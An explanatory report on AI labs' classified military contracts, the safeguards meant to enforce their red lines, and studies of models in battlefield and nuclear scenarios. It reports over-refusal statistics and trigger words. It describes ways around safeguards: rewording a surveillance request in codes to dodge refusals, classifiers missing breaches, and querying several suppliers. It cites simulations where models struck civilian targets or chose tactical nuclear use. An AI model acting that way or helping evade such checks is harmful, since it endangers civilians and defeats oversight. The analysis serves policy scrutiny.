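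The best evidence that the war has weakened support for weapons bans comes from the treaty that bans antipersonnel mines. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave it, citing the threat from Russia, and Ukraine announced its own withdrawal. Governments giving up an existing ban because they fear an invasion seem unlikely to accept a new ban on drones that could help stop one.

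Others see the war as a reason to write rules sooner. Developing drones that choose their own targets no longer requires a rich country's laboratory, and these drones could kill civilians or surrendering soldiers by mistake. If two armies can develop them in a few years, waiting until 2028 for a draft looks risky. Stop Killer Robots objected to the Geneva decision partly because it delays a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people.

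States can still ban a weapon after it has been heavily used in a war. They prohibited the use of poison gas in 1925, after both sides had used it in the First World War, and many states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, after decades of civilian deaths. Supporters of the mine ban negotiated it outside the UN convention, without the United States, Russia or China. The states that want rules on autonomous weapons could do the same, but a treaty without Russia would not bind the Russian army.

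Rules on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce than rules on land mines, which an inspector can recognize. Two drones with the same camera, computer and motors may differ only in a setting that lets one of them attack without an operator's approval, and a soldier could change that setting after the inspector leaves.

Narrower rules are more plausible than a complete ban. The ICRC has proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restricting the targets, location and duration of use for the rest. Such rules would probably allow a Hornet to search for military trucks on an empty road but not for soldiers in a village. Ukraine would lose less than it would under a complete ban, although its defense ministry's training data includes infantry.

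The war has probably made a complete ban less likely, mainly by changing the views of countries near Russia. Its effect on the Geneva talks is much harder to see. In December 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion, the previous review conference also failed to open treaty negotiations, and the United States was already proposing a voluntary code of conduct.

### Why promises tied to the law can change

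OpenAI's Pentagon contract limits autonomous weapons only where law or policy requires human control, so the limit depends on documents that OpenAI doesn't write. For example, if the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons required an operator to approve every attack on a vehicle carrying people, the contract would prohibit a model from ordering such attacks alone. The Pentagon could later delete that requirement without OpenAI's agreement, and the same contract could then allow those attacks.

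Lawyers can prevent this by tying a contract to the rules in force on a particular date. OpenAI says its contract does so, and the contract cites the January 2023 directive by date in a passage on testing. But the sentence on human control refers to law and policy without a date, so the Pentagon could argue that it means whatever policy is in force at the time. Even if that sentence were tied to the 2023 directive, it would require only "appropriate" judgment.

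Under NSPM-11, the Pentagon will review the directive every year, so a promise that depends on it could change just as often. The memorandum also discourages labs from setting their own limits by directing agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz connect this provision to the fight with Anthropic. A lab that wants to keep its government contracts therefore has a strong reason to promise only what the law already requires.

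Congress could make such promises firmer by putting them into law, which the Pentagon can't change by itself. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military plans attacks with AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress. It doesn't define human judgment, so officials would still decide how much is appropriate.

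The same bill would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. Guidance under President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI had set a similar limit, but NSPM-11 rescinded both. Other policies may still keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but a lab that had written "as current policy requires" into its contract would now have to find out which policies those are.

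## Can a lab's safety commitments hold when the customer is a military?

Only some safety commitments can hold. A lab can enforce a limit if it can see how the military uses the model and can stop that use. On a classified network, most of the lab's employees can't see how the model is used, so enforcement depends on the Pentagon's cooperation and on a few people with security clearances. The limits also don't cover helping officers choose targets, which is the use most likely to kill people by mistake.

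### Who can see a breach, and who can stop it?

Suppose a military analyst ignores OpenAI's rule against domestic surveillance, uploads a purchased file of phone locations, and asks the model where 5,000 Americans sleep, work and worship.

| Safeguard | Who can see the breach | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | The lab, if it can read his requests | The lab, by closing the account, unless a contract overrides the policy |
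| Contract clause | The Pentagon, and the lab if somebody tells it | Pentagon officials, or a court much later |
| Refusals trained into the model | The analyst, who gets the refusal | The model, unless he rewords the request |
| Classifiers run by the lab | Lab staff cleared to read what the software flags | The lab, by blocking the request |
| Cloud-only deployment | Anyone with access to the server's logs | The lab, if it controls the software on the servers |
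| Cleared staff on site | The staff, if somebody shows them the work | The analyst's superiors, if the staff object |
| Right to end the contract | Nobody, without another safeguard | The lab, after the fact |

A lab's policy and contract do little by themselves to restrain a military analyst, because his requests are classified and he won't report himself. Training the model to refuse works even when nobody is watching, but the analyst could disguise his request by replacing the phone numbers with codes and asking the model to group "devices" by where they spend the night.

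OpenAI says it uses all of these safeguards and claims that its deal has more guardrails than any earlier classified one, including Anthropic's. The claim has some merit. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts or change a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, while OpenAI says it keeps full control of its "safety stack," the software that checks what goes into and comes out of the model.

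The most useful part of that stack is probably the classifiers, smaller programs that flag prohibited requests. OpenAI says they will help it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, but "verify" is too strong. Suppose the military sends a million requests, 100 of which break the rules, and a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would raise about 10,100 alarms, only 95 of them real. Cleared staff would have to read, on average, more than 100 flagged requests to find one breach, and the classifier would miss five breaches entirely. These rates are hypothetical, and OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.

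The government has its own classified clouds, cut off from the public internet, so a cloud deployment doesn't necessarily send requests to OpenAI's offices. Classifiers can run inside these clouds, but only people with clearances and permission can read the results.

OpenAI says its cleared engineers and safety researchers will be "in the loop," which can't plausibly mean they approve every request. Biddle found a contract amendment dated February 27 that lets the company send engineers to "warfighting support settings," including combatant commands, to help government employees set up and use the system. These engineers may notice misuse, but inspecting the customer is a different job. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, which might explain what OpenAI can check. The documents released so far for Google and xAI have no such section, but this is weak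 evidence of laxer oversight because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified deployment contracts.

OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke it, but it would first have to discover the breach. Ending the contract would also risk the treatment Anthropic got for refusing the Pentagon's terms.

The red lines are also narrow. According to a comment from the University of Oxford, neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners. The analyst would not be breaking the rule if his 5,000 people were Danes.

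### Does keeping the model in the cloud rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because that "would require edge deployment," meaning the model runs on the weapon itself. Drones that have to work under jamming, as in Ukraine, do require this.

The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system doesn't depend on where the computing happens. A reconnaissance drone could, for example, send a photo of a parked howitzer over a satellite link to a model in the cloud. The model picks the howitzer as a target and sends its position to an attack drone, which flies there and uses a simple onboard tracker for the last few hundred meters. A ten-second delay would hardly matter because the howitzer isn't moving. If no person approves the choice of target, the drones and the model together are an autonomous weapon system, even though the frontier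 model runs in a data center.

Anthropic rejected a similar cloud-only compromise for roughly this reason. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, citing The Atlantic, the company thought the boundary between cloud and edge was "less a wall and more of a gradient." Mesh networks can connect drones to data centers, and an army will want to keep its drones connected to its best models for as long as it can. Hours after Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI accepted much the same arrangement.

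Anthropic was right about the engineering, and a cloud model could also write or debug the targeting code that a drone carries. Keeping the model off the drone makes some autonomous weapons impractical, mainly those meant to operate under heavy jamming. Preventing the model's use in the rest depends on OpenAI's classifiers and on a contract clause that applies only where law or policy requires human control.

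### Choosing targets from a data center

AI-assisted targeting is a more pressing problem than autonomous weapons. In the Iran war, Palantir's Maven Smart System, with Claude built in, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post report relayed by The Decoder. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before it.

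That is one target every 86 seconds, but several people working at once could still have checked each one. At ten minutes per target, the checks would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. The military has that many people, and planners may have approved many of the targets before the war. We can't tell from the total whether people checked the targets carefully or just clicked "accept."

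The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths. The worst known case came on the war's first day, when an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 175 people. Many suspected Claude, but Defense One cautions that it is only one part of a much larger system. There is no public evidence that Claude selected the school.

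Biddle recounts that Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had been used in that strike, and that Amodei said he didn't know. He was probably telling the truth. If so, a lab can supply software for a bombing campaign and be unable to find out whether it contributed to the campaign's worst mistake.

Asking can also be costly. The Anthropic executive's question about the Venezuela raid alarmed the Pentagon, Scientific American reports.

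### A model that rarely refuses

The Pentagon has also tried to weaken model refusals, the one safeguard that works without anyone watching. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates" in contract papers obtained by The Intercept.

Whether OpenAI agreed is disputed. The phrase appears in a contract version labeled P00003, and both sides signed a separate document on February 6 that seems to accept an expanded P00003. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the phrase had been signed, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft, that the company rejected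 it, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it.

OpenAI's denial deserves some weight because it is specific, and releasing the signed contract would disprove it if it were false. The lawyer's reversal could have been an honest correction of a filing mistake. Either way, OpenAI itself confirms that the Pentagon asked.

The request had some basis. *WARBENCH*, a 2026 paper by Li, Wang and colleagues at two Hong Kong universities and a Chinese one, tested nine models on 136 battlefield scenarios based on real wars since 1945. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 25 of them (18.4%). An officer who needs a lawful plan can't rely on a tool that refuses this often.

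These refusals also had little to do with danger. The three closed commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, though Li and colleagues judged the violence in them just as severe. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" could trigger refusals to questions about the military's own rules.

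A better request would have been for fewer mistaken refusals. "Minimal refusal rates" also covers justified refusals, so a model that never refused anything would meet the request. Labs already make some concessions of this kind. In 2025, Anthropic advertised that its Claude Gov models refuse less often when handling classified material.

OpenAI, too, has not settled who decides how the military uses its models. On March 3, 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He said the Pentagon would listen to the company's technical expertise but didn't want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026) adds that Altman hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough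 for the government to keep working with it "even if our safety stack annoys them."

OpenAI has promised its staff and the public that it controls its safety stack. It has also accepted that it doesn't control military operations, and most people would agree that a software company shouldn't choose which bridge to bomb. These commitments can conflict, because blocking a request can itself affect an operation. If a classifier stops a targeting request in the middle of a raid, OpenAI will think it has exercised its control over the safety stack, and the commander will think a contractor has interfered with the mission. OpenAI hasn't published an explanation of which commitment would take precedence.

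### Do safety frameworks and laws cover military use?

Frontier labs publish safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These list dangerous abilities to test for and the protections a lab must add if a model has them. The 2025 versions covered abilities such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and speeding up AI research.

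The labs' safety frameworks contain no general exemption for military customers, so a model that the Pentagon uses should have gone through the same tests as any other. But they set no limit on how often a model may mistake a school for a barracks, because they are meant to prevent catastrophes that a model makes possible, and an army can already bomb the wrong building without AI. Anthropic's framework also lets the company give trusted users a version with fewer safeguards, and government agencies are obvious candidates.

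The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If the French army builds a targeting assistant on a Mistral model, the act doesn't cover the assistant. But if Mistral also sells that model to businesses in Europe, it still has to meet the act's requirements for general-purpose models, so the army may benefit indirectly from the paperwork.

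California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out "lawful activity of the federal government." The law therefore requires a lab to plan for a criminal using its model in a cyberattack, but not for the Pentagon lawfully doing the same.

Outside evaluators rarely get access to the military versions of models. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, acknowledges that tests of public models can't predict how a version adapted for the military will behave. Under the 2025 contracts, the labs were to forecast the risks of their next models for the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist, told Biddle that relying on companies to report the dangers of their own products is a conflict of interest. Her concern is reasonable, but the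 labs know more about their unreleased models than anyone else, so it makes sense to ask them for forecasts and have somebody independent check them.

The Pentagon does its own testing, but its methods don't suit agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. In June 2026 it promised "rigorous testing" when it launched Agent Network, which uses agents to scan intelligence continuously and offer commanders options.

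*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions that agents weaken. One is that troops will use the same system that testers examined. But an agent that remembers past work changes slightly every week, even if nobody updates it, and an officer can connect it to a new database after testing.

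Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrow claims, such as that an agent performs one defined mission within known limits, but not a general claim that the agent is safe. They also recommend that approvals expire. Expiring approvals would suit software far better than a single test before delivery, but they require testers, and the Pentagon has halved its operational testing office.

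### How reliable are the models?

Frontier models answer questions about the rules of war quite well but apply the rules less reliably, especially when they are given bad information. Johns and colleagues gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American military law and ethics rules, and the models scored between 81% and 95%. But the questions are fairly easy. One is about when an attack that will kill 15 civilians is allowed, and two of the three answer choices are that it is always allowed and that it is never allowed.

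In a harder test by Li and colleagues, each model had to write a plan of attack. The scenarios included legal problems such as human shields and military positions beside protected sites. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of the places where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. The most common violation was disproportionate force. The models usually broke a rule because they failed to identify that it applied. Asking them to reason step by step before writing the plan raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

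Three small models that could run on a laptop complied only 31% to 38.5% of the time, and compressing them to save memory reduced this to between 7.5% and 14.5%. An army that wants to run a language model on board a vehicle or drone, so that jamming can't cut off access to it, would have to use a model closer in size to these.

Claude, the best model in the study, scored 0.84 out of 1 for plans made with complete information and 0.74 when 40% of it was missing. When the researchers replaced the same share with contradictory reports, its score fell to 0.48. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the contradiction. This is probably the study's most worrying result for anyone planning a real operation, because enemies try to deceive each other, and both armies in Ukraine use decoys.

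A serious weakness of the study is that three of the models tested also graded the answers. Military lawyers wrote the grading checklists, and in a sample of 27 scenarios the automatic judges agreed with human experts about 89% of the time. That agreement is high enough to distinguish Claude's score from that of a model small enough to run on a laptop, but not from GPT-5.4 Pro's. The scenarios were chosen to be legally difficult, so the models should make fewer errors in routine work.

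Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts with three older models, all of which attacked some civilian targets. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90, so a military's choice of supplier could greatly affect how many civilian targets are attacked.

Two other studies tested nuclear decisions. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides chose secretly from 30 options, ranging from surrender to nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing.

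GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a time limit and in every game with one. A tester who had tried only the games without a limit would have thought it the most cautious of the three models.

The games had no human players for comparison, and a model may treat a war game as a game rather than a real decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates when it asked models for advice instead. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the countries and wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of its answers, nearly always a threat. Gemini, the model most likely to recommend a strike, did so 1.9% of the time.

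The advice was also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. Some of this variation comes from a setting that makes the models' answers vary, which the researchers left at its usual level. But an officer who asks only once won't know that asking again might produce different advice.

None of these studies tested a military version of a model, and the labs have since released stronger ones that probably make fewer mistakes. That may not make the combination of officer and model much safer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of cadets at the US Military Academy, describes earlier research in which people overlooked more errors when the software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, which it calls automation bias. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the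 Pentagon office that rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons, similarly treats generals who trust their dashboards too much as a bigger risk than killer drones.

### What staff at Google and OpenAI asked for

Lab employees wrote several letters about these limits in 2026. The best known, "We Will Not Be Divided," came out during the last days of Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon. Its signers asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The Decoder's early count was 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. By March 10, almost 900 people had signed, according to Fortune (2026).

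OpenAI's leaders seemed at first to agree. On February 27, Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that Altman had told staff in a memo that he would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. That afternoon he told a staff meeting that a deal with the Pentagon was emerging, according to Goldman's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (2026). OpenAI announced the deal that evening.

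Some OpenAI staff thought the red lines lacked substance. Leo Gao, who works on alignment at the company, publicly criticized it for accepting "all lawful purposes" and then adding "window dressing," according to Fortune (2026). Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left over the controversy. Days after the announcement, OpenAI strengthened the surveillance clause. The staff's objections probably helped, though many customers and commentators were complaining too.

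In April more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, made the more radical demand that Google refuse all classified work. They argued that Google can't monitor its models on isolated networks, so misuse could happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*). This is a better argument than the one in the February letter, because a red line is worth very little if nobody at the company can check whether it is being followed, however well it is written.

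The letter sent to Google's chief executive on April 27 had no visible effect. The next day, Reuters relayed a report that the company had already signed a classified deal. A staff revolt had been enough to end Google's work on Maven in 2018, but by 2026 several rivals were ready to take the work, and the Pentagon had just punished a company for refusing its terms.

### Does working with the military make its AI safer?

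Supporters of engagement argue that the military will use AI anyway, so careful companies should supply it. OpenAI says that the people defending the United States should have the best tools and that a good outcome requires close collaboration between labs and government. Under the 2025 contracts, lab engineers and policy staff join the Pentagon in simulation exercises, and Google gives seminars on responsible AI. An officer who has seen a model misled by contradictory reports in an exercise may trust it less in a war. If the careful labs stayed away, the Pentagon could use xAI's models, which came with no reported limits, or an open-weight model that no company monitors.

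Critics reply that the careful labs have less influence than they think. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that using several suppliers at once weakens each one's ability to enforce its rules. Suppose four models each refuse 90% of improper requests, independently of one another. An officer who tries all four will get an answer about 34% of the time, compared with 10% if he had only one. In practice the refusals would overlap, so the figure would be lower than 34%, but adding a supplier would never reduce his chance of getting an answer.

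Working with a military may also change the lab more than it changes the military. In two and a half years, OpenAI went from banning military work to considering uses related to targeting. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told Biddle that such close cooperation "casts some doubt on the supposed contractual limits." People who spend a year helping a unit get more from a model will naturally come to see its refusals as bugs. Many of the refusals are bugs, which makes the others harder to defend.

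Anthropic is the best evidence that a lab's commitments don't inevitably erode gradually. It kept its last two limits even when doing so put billions of dollars in revenue at risk. But the Pentagon responded by replacing Anthropic with suppliers that accepted its terms, so the company protected its own commitments without much changing what the military can do.

Staying out has the same drawback, as Google found when Maven carried on without it.

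The argument for engagement would be much stronger with one public example of a lab's staff or software stopping a harmful military use. Classified examples may exist. Without revealing any missions, OpenAI could publish how many requests its classifiers blocked each quarter and how many of those blocks the Pentagon asked it to lift. A report of zero blocks could mean either that nobody had broken the rules or that the classifiers had missed every breach. But a rising number of lifted blocks would be an early warning that the limits were weakening.
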